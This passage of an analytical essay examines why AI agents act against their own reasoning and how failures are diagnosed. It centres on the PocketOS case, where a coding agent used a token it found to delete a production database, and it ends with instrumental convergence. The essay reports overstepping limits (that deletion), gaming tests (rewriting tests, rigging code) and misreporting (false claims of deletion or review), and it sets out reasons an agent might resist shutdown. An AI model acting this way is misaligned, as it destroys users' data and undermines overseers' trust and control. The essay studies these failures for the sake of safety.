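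These experiments changed one entry at a time and did not test a complete system for shortening an agent's history, but their results suggest what a summary should keep. Suppose the maintenance agent stores the wrong rounding rule in the live database, realizes its mistake, and works out the right rule just before the harness shortens its context. The summary "Rounding rule corrected" would be dangerous because the database still has the wrong rule. The summary should record what the agent stored, what it should have stored, and that it has not yet made the change. It could safely leave out the twenty failed attempts that came before, which contain little information about the database and may give the agent a pattern to copy.

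## Actions that do not follow from the agent's reasoning

An agent can get its facts, its goal and its plan right and then do something else. One version of the maintenance agent wrote that the code was probably broken and that it would patch the code, but its next tool call edited the test. People also act against their own conclusions, and philosophers have long disagreed about how this is possible.

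### Weakness of will

A person might watch another episode even though they think it would be better to go to bed and could easily do so. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment *weakness of will*. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this never happens, because nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two options.

Donald Davidson gave the puzzle its modern form in a 1970 essay, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" He considers three claims, roughly as follows:

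1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that another, which they believe they are free to do, would be better.

The first two claims seem to rule out the third. Davidson keeps all three by distinguishing a judgment that is relative to certain reasons from an outright judgment. The viewer concludes that going to bed is better in light of everything she has considered. But the second claim is about outright judgments, and she hasn't judged outright that going to bed is better. She is irrational because she doesn't act on all her reasons, but her judgments don't contradict each other.

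Davidson's first two claims tie judging, wanting and acting closely together, but nothing in a language-model agent guarantees those ties. The agent's reasoning and its tool call are both text, and the model generates the tool call from a context that contains the reasoning along with everything else. It can therefore write a tool call that doesn't match the reasoning.

As with people, it is hard to tell whether an artificial agent's action went against its judgment. The sentence "I will patch the code" may not express whatever determined the next tool call, and editing the wrong file may be a slip, like a typing error. Under Davidson's first claim, if we infer what an agent wants only from what it does, it will always seem to have done what it wanted most, which rules out weakness of will by definition. We therefore need some evidence of the agent's beliefs and values besides the action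 in question.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported deleting confidential information when the data was still accessible. These false reports alone do not show that the agents' actions departed from their reasoning, because the agents may have done exactly what that reasoning recommended.

### Measuring the belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues looked for better evidence in a very simple setting. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, a 9-by-9 text grid in which it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step the model saw the whole grid, including its own position, but no record of earlier steps. It then reasoned and chose one of four moves. The researchers collected 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions.

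To estimate the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes estimated the probability that the agent was in each possible position, that it had the key and that the door was open. To estimate the agent's values, the researchers gave each state of the game a number and adjusted the numbers to predict the agent's moves as well as possible. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's values from its actions.

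An action can fall short because it wasn't the best choice given the agent's beliefs, or because the agent didn't know enough to find the best choice. To separate these, let EV(*a*) be the expected value of the action the agent took, *M* the highest expected value of any action given its beliefs, and *K* the expected value if it could learn the true state before choosing:

expected regret = *K* − EV(*a*)

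belief-action gap = *M* − EV(*a*)

value of perfect information = *K* − *M*

Expected regret is the sum of the other two, because *M* cancels. In the nightly build, where the agent put the probability of broken code at 0.7, *M* is 6.4 and *K* is 10:

| Action | Expected regret | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the code | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Ask the maintainer | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
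| Rewrite the test | 21 | 17.4 | 3.6 |

The agent that patches the code has a regret of 3.6, which only better information could remove. Rewriting the test instead adds 17.4 to the regret, because an agent that does so acts against its own estimates.

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice for each decision in the grid. The first time, they forced the model to name a move immediately, and the second time they let it reason. The averages were:

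| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by 43 percent, but expected regret fell by only 15 percent because the value of information rose. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs and values but did not make its estimate of its situation more precise.

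The units come from the fitted values. When the agent's state is certain, a difference of 1 means that the value model predicts one move about 2.7 times as often as another. On that scale, a gap of 0.467 means that it predicts the best move about 1.6 times as often as the chosen one, and a gap of 0.268 means about 1.3 times as often. These differences are modest, but they are averages, and the differences in individual decisions can be large. In one decision, expected regret fell from 2.386 to 0.205.

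### Moving into walls

In the three most striking examples, the agent tried to move into a wall. When the researchers separately asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time.

These three cases look like weakness of will, but the evidence is thin. They come from a set of 13 decisions selected mostly because they had gone wrong. Asking the model whether the square to the left is a wall was also a new request, and it directed the model's attention to that square. As the researchers acknowledge, the question may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it chose the move. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had stated in its original reasoning that the direction was blocked and recommended another move.

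A larger analysis of 1,276 decisions suggests that the agent usually does what its reasoning leads to. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the agent to choose a move. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 35 percent early in the reasoning and 92 percent by the last quarter. At the last interruption, the forced choice matched the eventual move in every decision. In about half of the decisions, the preferred move had stopped changing by the midpoint of the reasoning, though the second half may have confirmed the choice.

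Changing the text of the reasoning also changed the move. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that had followed that reasoning, and 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made. Adding a sentence asserting that the second most likely move was correct always switched the choice when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70 percent. Even when that probability was 95 percent or more, the added sentence switched the choice 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases.

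The model's preferences sometimes got worse without any sign of a false belief. In 161 instances, the preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one during the reasoning. In 66 of these, the model still correctly answered all six questions about its current state, which covered the walls, the key and the door. But someone can know where all the walls are and still misjudge the shortest route, so those 66 changes may be faulty inferences, which also count toward the belief-action gap.

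### How reliable the measurement is

When the agent reasoned before moving, the value model correctly predicted only 45.2 percent of its moves from states held out of training. When the agent did not reason, a separate value model predicted 29.2 percent, where guessing among four moves would get 25 percent. When the agent makes a move that the value model ranks low, it may have acted against its values, or the researchers may have misestimated them. Predictions this poor make the second explanation hard to rule out. Some of the fall in the gap between the two conditions could also come from using a different value model for each.

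Davidson's first claim also raises a problem for this method. The method derives the agent's values from its moves, so an agent that consistently went toward a useless square would appear to value it. The method can detect departures from the agent's usual pattern, but not whether the pattern itself goes against the agent's judgment.

In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, the researchers trained the same kind of value model on optimal moves instead of the agent's moves. Its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The agent's internal activity therefore contains enough information to identify good moves, which supports the idea that the agent fails to use information it has. But part of the difference must come from randomness in the agent's moves, which makes them harder to predict from any information than optimal moves, which follow a fixed rule.

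A more serious problem with the estimates of belief is that the position probe became less accurate after the agent reasoned. On states held out of training, it identified the exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after, compared with 2.6 percent by chance. The share of guesses within one square of the right one fell from 95.5 to 60.8 percent. The probes after reasoning read only the last three tokens, or pieces of text, before the answer, and by then the model's activity may have had more to do with the chosen move than with the agent's position. It seems unlikely that the agent became less sure of its position by thinking about a grid that it could still see.

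A blurred reading can produce the reported pattern even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the maintenance agent rewrites the test while believing that the code is broken with probability 0.7, but a poor probe reads this belief as 0.5. Asking then appears to be the best action, worth 6, and rewriting appears to be worth −5. The measured gap falls from 17.4 to 11, and the measured value of information rises from 3.6 to 4. Both changes are in the same direction as those in the grid.

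Okcu and colleagues repeated the calculation on the 2,465 decisions in which every probe's best guess was correct both times, and the gap still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. Wrong best guesses therefore cannot explain this fall, but blurring still could, because the probes' uncertainty rose in these decisions too. Nearly all of these decisions must also involve states from the probes' training, because accuracy on unfamiliar states was only 13.1 percent. On unfamiliar states, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, while expected regret barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.670.

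I therefore consider the belief-action gap a useful definition that still lacks a reliable measurement. The experiments with altered reasoning are more persuasive because they don't depend on the probes or the value model. But all of this evidence comes from one small model in simple grids.

### Rational value risk

Qian and He study a similar failure with more models and more realistic tasks. They measure the gap between a model's score and that of its perfectly rational counterpart, which they call *rational value risk*. On tasks with known answers, the counterpart always scores 1, so the risk is the model's error rate.

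Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had a risk of 0.042 on grade-school arithmetic problems and 0.885 on recent competition mathematics, which means only that it answered 95.8 percent of the easy problems and 11.5 percent of the hard ones correctly. The researchers infer that its reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder, but it isn't irrational to fail at a problem one lacks the ability to solve.

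The formal definition also does not distinguish irrationality from inability. It defines the rational counterpart as the best strategy available under any setting of the model's parameters. Since the parameters store most of a model's knowledge, the counterpart may have knowledge and skills that the actual model lacks. It would be fairer to compare the model's answers with the best ones it can produce, which the researchers could have approximated from the 64 answers they sampled for each question.

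Another of their experiments is closer to this. They had the model answer the same question several times and took the most common answer. On a set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of votes from 2 to 32 reduced the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.451 to 0.212, a drop of more than half, without the model learning anything new. The remaining errors could come from inability or from a mistake that the model tends to repeat. Voting helped less on competition problems.

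The errors that voting removed show that a model can fail at something it is able to do. They are not examples of weakness of will, since the model may have reasoned to a wrong answer and given it in one attempt, and reasoned correctly in another.

### Consistent and random errors

The split of error into bias and variance offers a way to measure such inconsistency. *The Hot Mess of AI*, from Anthropic's fellowship program, defines *error-incoherence* as the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

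error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent attempts the same repair many times, and each attempt scores 1 if a test passes and 0 if it fails. If the pass rate is *p*, the mean squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The share due to variance is then simply *p*:

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
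|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

An agent that always fails makes perfectly consistent errors, whether it has the wrong goal or lacks the ability. One that nearly always succeeds gets a high inconsistency score because its few errors are irregular. The researchers calculated this score for coding agents by combining the results of many tests. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the probabilities the model gave to each option.

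The researchers tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The random share of error increased with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had a much higher random share of error than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. But setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for most models.

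The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or rose as models got larger, but the trend was noisy.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes the interpretation of these results because a ratio doesn't measure how well a system pursues a goal. A system with tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller has almost no error but counts as highly incoherent. He also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. The smallest models made consistent errors because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they had the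 wrong goal.

The researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence".

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, only a few answers have a short plausible argument, while more have a long one. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, not the model. The correlation would still be real, but it wouldn't show that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

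The choice of tasks also limits the results. The researchers needed tasks with clear targets, and they believe the training objective for these tasks did not differ meaningfully from the intended one. They were therefore unlikely to find the consistent errors that appear when training rewards the wrong thing. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash rigged its code to pass a wrong test in all 120 attempts, which would give it an error-incoherence of zero. The results don't establish that random errors dominate in an agent's work generally, though they may well dominate on science questions.

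### The same agent on the same task

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared successful and failed attempts using existing records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents do office and technical work with tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and code repositories. Twenty-two models had attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, the model failed all three times in 65 percent, succeeded all three times in 12.5 percent, and had mixed results in the other 515 (22.5 percent).

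A model that fails a task three times may still be capable of it. If it succeeds in one attempt out of ten, it will fail three in a row 73 percent of the time. The 22.5 percent figure therefore probably understates how often agents fail at tasks they can sometimes do.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. He then scored each run's overlap with this list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. In the 488 mixed pairs for which he could make a list, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was not statistically detectable in the first half of the run, reached 0.015 three quarters of the way through, and was clear only at the end.

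Calls to unlisted tools also tended to cluster. After a call to an unlisted tool, the probability that the next call would also be to an unlisted tool was 22.7 percentage points higher than after a call to a listed one. In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone in a code repository, which took six steps in a successful run. In a failed run, it took the same first five steps, then fetched a web page in a different format and made 32 more calls to unlisted tools without writing the required file.

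Lee concludes that random departures from the usual path accumulate and cause failure. The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks. But an agent that has already made a mistake may try unlisted tools because the listed ones have stopped working. The use of unlisted tools would then be a symptom of the earlier mistake, which would also explain why the difference appears so late. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both which tools the agent uses and whether it succeeds, and he proposes an experiment to steer some runs back to the listed tools.

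An agent's success rate is not enough to identify the faulty step. A maintenance agent might misread the release notes on three nights out of ten, or it might read them correctly every night but edit the wrong file on three. It would succeed 70 percent of the time in either case, but it would be acting against its reasoning only in the second.

### Whether averaging several attempts helps

Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science benchmark and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias did not change. If the squared bias and the variance are each 0.25, averaging ten answers reduces the total error from 0.5 to 0.275, and averaging more answers cannot reduce it below 0.25.

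Voting can even make errors more frequent, because it favors whatever the model does most often. Suppose the maintenance agent always either patches the code or wrongly rewrites the test, and its attempts are independent. A majority vote would have these effects:

| Chance that one attempt rewrites the test | Chance that a vote of 3 does | Chance that a vote of 11 does |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
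| 60% | 65% | 75% |

An agent can make several attempts at a task in separate copies of the code, or write several proposals before carrying any of them out. It can't compare results by repeating an irreversible action, such as deleting a database. It also can't average its actions as a model averages probabilities, because part of a patch is useless, so someone has to choose among the attempts. If the agent chooses the one that passes the most tests, it will favor any attempt in which it rigged the tests.

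Another option is to restart a run that seems to be going wrong. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. Lee did not test this experimentally, and the estimate assumes that the new run would match the overlap of successful runs. Across the 515 mixed pairs, only 49 percent of runs succeeded, so an ordinary new run might provide only about half of the estimated gain. An operator also wouldn't know in advance which tasks were in the mixed group, and would waste restarts on tasks that the model almost never completes.

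When an agent reasons correctly but then chooses the wrong action, it could keep the reasoning and sample only the action again. This takes little compute, but it probably wouldn't have helped much in the grid, where the model's preference usually settled long before it acted. Reasoning again from the start gives the agent a better chance of reaching a different conclusion. Before a step that it can't undo, the maintenance agent could reason through the decision several times from the start and, if the proposals differ, ask the maintainer. Agreement would be less informative than disagreement, because every attempt might rely on the same outdated README.

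## Finding out which step failed

Repeated runs can show whether an agent's errors are regular, but someone investigating an accident usually has one run and several explanations that fit it. The loss of a company's live database in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to choose among them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that login details in one place did not match those in another. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud provider,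 Railway.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it also allowed deleting storage. The agent sent one command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the production database on the volume and the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24.

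The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

News reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered the missing months of data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats the data as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover it. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote after more than 30 hours without an answer from Railway, but later reports supersede them. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper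 confirmed this, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full."

The reports also disagree about the task. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the agent was assigned to fix the mismatch, whereas Crane says it came across the mismatch while doing something else. Jacobs writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Crane's account is the closest to first-hand, and the Zambian Observer credits his post, so its version is probably a garbled summary. The difference matters for the diagnosis because an agent told to fix the mismatch went wrong only in how it did so, whereas on Crane's account nobody had asked the agent to fix it.

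### Three diagnoses and the provider's part

The agent may have had a false belief about the volume. It wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the guess had been right, PocketOS would have lost only some test data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab calls the deleted volume a production volume, so the agent may have mistaken one volume for another. Or it may have known which volume it was deleting without realizing that production depended on it.

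Another diagnosis is that the agent put finishing its task above a rule against unrequested destructive acts. It later quoted such a rule from its instructions, but the rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Still, a rule against erasing code history without permission surely applies to erasing a database. The agent may have seen this and underweighted the constraint, or it may have taken the rule literally and missed an unstated requirement.

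Finally, deleting a volume is unlikely to fix a credential mismatch, since login details are usually stored in configuration files, but it sometimes can. Some packaged databases save their password on the volume when they first start and ignore later changes to the configuration. With a test database, wiping the volume and starting again is a crude but common fix. Abdelwahab describes the original problem as unrelated to the database, but neither he nor Crane gives enough detail to rule out a mismatch of this kind. If the agent did face one, its inference from end to means may have been sound, given what it believed about the volume.

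A single command was enough because Railway deleted a volume immediately when a program requested it through the API. A person who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster.

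Some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

### The repair test

To choose between diagnoses, an investigator can correct one element, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the agent's decision changes. In the PocketOS case, the investigator would restore the agent's context from just before the deletion command, connect the agent to a simulated copy of Railway, and let it continue.

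The investigator first has to rerun the agent several times without any repair, because its output varies from run to run. If it deletes the volume in half of those reruns, a useless repair tested only once would have a 50 percent chance of appearing to work. Over 20 reruns, a useless repair has only about a 2 percent chance of producing five or fewer deletions, so a drop that large would be evidence that the repair helps.

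| Correction | What fewer deletions would suggest |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the volume holds the production database | It acted on a false belief about the volume |
| Tell it that the rule covers all destructive acts, including deleting storage | It read the rule too narrowly or gave it too little weight |
| Tell it that deleting the volume cannot fix the mismatch | It was wrong about the means |

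It is hard to change one step in an agent's reasoning without affecting the others. Telling an agent about the production database corrects a belief, but it also warns the agent that something valuable is at stake, which could make it more careful about the rule. Giving another batch of agents a general warning, with no facts about the volume, would help separate the two effects.

The investigator also has to decide whether to look for a change in the agent's decision or in the resulting loss. If Railway had delayed the deletion by 48 hours without telling the agent, the agent would presumably have sent the same command, but Crane could have undone the deletion. Railway's design therefore helped cause the loss but not the decision.

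Any of the three corrections might well have stopped the deletion. If each would have, then the deletion required all three faults, and the test identifies all three as causes but cannot rank them or single one out as the real cause. An engineer can fix whichever is easiest.

### When several faults each suffice

The test has more trouble when any one of several faults is enough by itself. Suppose the maintenance agent has two faults on the same night. It has misread the release notes, so it puts the probability of broken code at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.7, and it also cares only about whether the test passes. Using the values from the nightly build, it would choose as follows:

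| Probability that the code is broken | What the agent cares about | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A passing test | Rewrite the test |
| 0.7 | A passing test | Rewrite the test |
| 0.1 | Correct invoices | Rewrite the test |
| 0.7 | Correct invoices | Patch the code |

The investigator starts in the top row, where both the belief and the goal are faulty. Correcting only the belief doesn't change what the agent does, because it still wants only a passing test. Correcting only the goal doesn't either, because an agent that thinks the test is probably outdated will rewrite it to protect the invoices. An investigator who tries one repair at a time would therefore wrongly rule out both faults, even though the agent would have patched the code if both had been corrected.

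It helps to run the test in reverse, by giving a sound agent one fault at a time. In the nightly build, either fault alone makes the agent rewrite the test, so the reverse test finds both. It would miss the faults in the PocketOS case if the failure required all three, since adding any one to a sound agent would not cause it. Each test can catch faults the other misses, but a complete answer requires trying every combination of sound and faulty elements. Three elements have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, and each combination needs its own batch of reruns.

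Several faults do occur together in practice. When Wang and colleagues corrected every false claim they had linked to a defect, the agents solved only 11.7 percent of the tasks they had failed, partly because other defects remained. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a method that traces a failure back through the dependencies between steps. The method identifies the wrong cause 28 percent of the time, and 41 percent of those errors occur when separate earlier failures affect the same step.

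In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failed coding agents, annotators identified the earliest decisive error in each run, wrote a corrected version of that step without looking at the official solution, and let the agent continue from there. The paper treats a successful repair as evidence that the step lay on a causal path to the failure, but not as proof that it was the only cause.

### What the agent said afterward

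After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In its reply, which he calls a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, that it had run a destructive action nobody asked for, and that it should have found a non-destructive solution. These admissions fit all three diagnoses, so the reply doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. When a model explains an earlier action, it continues a text that includes the action, the bad result and a question about what went wrong. It can reread that text, but it has no other record of how it chose the action. A confession is a likely continuation of the text, whatever caused the failure.

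An investigator could check how much the confession adds by giving the same record to a different model and asking it to answer as if it had been the agent. If that model also produced a confession of guessing, an outsider could have inferred the original confession from the record.

Parts of the confession can be checked. The trajectory would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command. It is harder to establish whether the agent "guessed", and the best evidence would be any reasoning it wrote beforehand. Crane's post includes the command and the confession but not that reasoning.

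Agents often misdescribe their own actions, even when the record is clear. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents that had skipped files often claimed to have reviewed them all, despite having a record of which ones they had opened. If agents can misreport what they did, there is little reason to trust their reports of why they did it, which they have less to check against.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can influence the action. When Okcu and colleagues altered a small model's reasoning in the grid game, its moves usually changed to match. But the reasoning may still be an incomplete account of the choice. Wang and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily faithful to what it computes, so they checked their diagnoses with replays. Crane's agent has likewise supplied three hypotheses that an investigator could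 test.

### How well people and models find the step

Researchers study this as a task called *failure attribution*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Step accuracy* is how often a method picks that step. When several agents work together, *agent accuracy* is how often the method picks a step taken by the responsible agent. Picking the right agent is easier than picking the right step because one agent may take many steps.

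The standard benchmark is Who&When, from 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the original work had language models judge the whole transcript at once, go through it step by step, or search it by repeated halving. *DeFA* (2026) reports that, across three setups, the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22 to 27 percent of runs, came within three steps in about 60 percent, and named the right agent in 41 to 47 percent.

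Newer methods do better, but unevenly. Bi and colleagues convert a run into a graph of steps and use a language model to check separately for each type of failure, such as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it. The method then selects the candidate whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. Its reported accuracy at finding the exact step ranged from 25.4 to 77.8 percent on the 126 Who&When runs by automatically generated systems, and from 22.4 to 34.5 percent on the 58 runs by hand-built ones.

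Some of these errors may be in the labels. *AgentRx* (2026) discusses a run in which a web-browsing agent could not open some documents at step 3. Who&When labels that step as the cause of the failure, but the agent later recovered from the problem, so something else must have made the run fail. Bi and colleagues argue more generally that the benchmark tends to mark the first potential mistake, which a capable agent may go on to correct.

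People don't always agree on which step failed. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers labeled failed runs of multi-agent systems. Before discussing their answers, they had an agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators for *TrajAudit* reached 0.78 on the decisive step in coding runs, using a different measure of agreement. A method may therefore be better than its score against one person's labels suggests, but this much disagreement is too small to explain a score of 25 percent.

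Researchers can avoid relying on human judgment by creating the failures themselves. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This reverses the repair test and shows that the inserted error was enough to cause the failure. However, inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, and each run has only one inserted error. *DeFA* notes that some runs in the benchmark still have more than one acceptable answer.

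In real runs, which step counts as the failure also depends on the question being asked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a failure's *origin*, the earliest deviation that led to it, from its *decisive step*, the one whose correction would have prevented it. In the PocketOS run, the origin was arguably the decision to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, and the decisive step could be the deletion command, which the agent could still have withheld. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every contributing step instead of choosing one. When an agent repeats a fruitless search, for example, the first attempt counts as legitimate exploration and every repetition as an error. In the PocketOS run, the labeled steps would probably include the search for a token.

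Looking for false claims in the agent's reasoning narrows the search for the failed step only a little, because in the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied, only about one in 26 false claims was linked to a defect in the patch.

### How categories change the leading cause

Studies that sort many failures by type also disagree about which type is the most common. Misused information comes first in Zhao, Li and colleagues' terminal tasks, missed requirements in most of Zhou and colleagues' repair tasks, and broken constraints in Tang and colleagues' developer complaints. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the origin was a decision in 40 of 95 failed runs (42 percent). The agents and tasks differed, so some of the disagreement may be real. But the categories alone could produce much of it, as the PocketOS deletion shows when one tries to fit it into several schemes:

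| Scheme | Likely label for the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Acting on an unverified assumption |
| Tang and colleagues | Breaking a constraint, going beyond the request and misdiagnosing the project, all at once |
| Bi and colleagues | Not following instructions, or lacking essential information |
| Shah and colleagues | A mistake, if the agent could not have predicted the harm |

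In a thousand incidents like this one, false belief would be the leading cause under the scheme in the top row, but three causes would tie for first under Tang and colleagues' scheme. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary the organization marks as AI-generated, gives another diagnosis, that the agent misinterpreted a routine task.

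Rules about what to count have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues blame the earliest faulty stage, which favors missed requirements over faulty code. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* leaves out runs that failed because of infrastructure errors, so infrastructure could not be its leading cause. A fairer comparison would sort the same runs under several schemes. *AgentRx* partly does this by applying its own categories to 1,022 runs from MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems.

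*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the evaluation and the surrounding software before blaming an agent. If the evidence still fits several causes, it advises recording the verdict as "unresolved" and naming the missing observation. It warns that polling several language models cannot replace that evidence. For PocketOS, the missing observation is what the agent wrote about the volume before it sent the command. Railway could act without it, and within days extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which would have protected Crane's data under any of the three diagnoses.

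## Whether better reasoning makes an agent safer

The PocketOS agent would probably have left the storage volume alone if it had known that production depended on it. Accidents like this suggest that better reasoning would make agents safer. But many AI safety researchers fear that an agent with a bad goal would do more harm if it were better at working out how to achieve it.

### When better reasoning helps

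The case for better reasoning starts with the harms people have recorded. Gupta's agent moved files into a folder that apparently did not exist, and GPT-5.6 deleted home directories by mistake. Nobody has shown that either agent was trying to destroy anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* notes that AI models often fail in ways that seem random and serve no coherent goal. Better beliefs and plans would prevent many such accidents, provided the agent has the right goal.

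Whether better reasoning makes an agent safer depends on how likely the agent's goal is to be wrong and how much more harm a better reasoner would do in pursuing a wrong goal. As an invented example, suppose an operator can replace an agent with a better reasoner that has the same goal. If the goal is right, accidents cause a loss of 10 a year with the old agent and 2 with the new one. If the goal is wrong, the total loss is 20 a year with the old agent and 1,000 with the new one, which finds more effective ways to pursue it. The replacement reduces the loss by 8 in the first case and increases it by 980 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a wrong goal is below about 0.8 percent. If the loss from the new agent pursuing a wrong goal were only 100, the threshold would rise to about 9 percent.

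### The argument from instrumental convergence

The best-known reason to expect much more harm has three premises:

1. An agent may have an end that its makers did not intend.
2. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for a wide range of ends.
3. A better reasoner is more likely to recognize such means and use them.

If all three are true, an agent with a wrong end becomes more dangerous as its means-ends reasoning improves, because it will compete with people for resources and resist correction. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain means serve many different ends. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring money or computing power, gathering information, and stopping others from changing one's ends. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in papers from 2008 and 2012.

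An agent doesn't have to fear being switched off to resist it. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, since it can't fetch anything once someone has switched it off. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it means to pursue something as a means in this way. Roughly, an agent that took action *a* intended an outcome *o* if some alternative action *a′* would have been at least as good for it had *o* been guaranteed:

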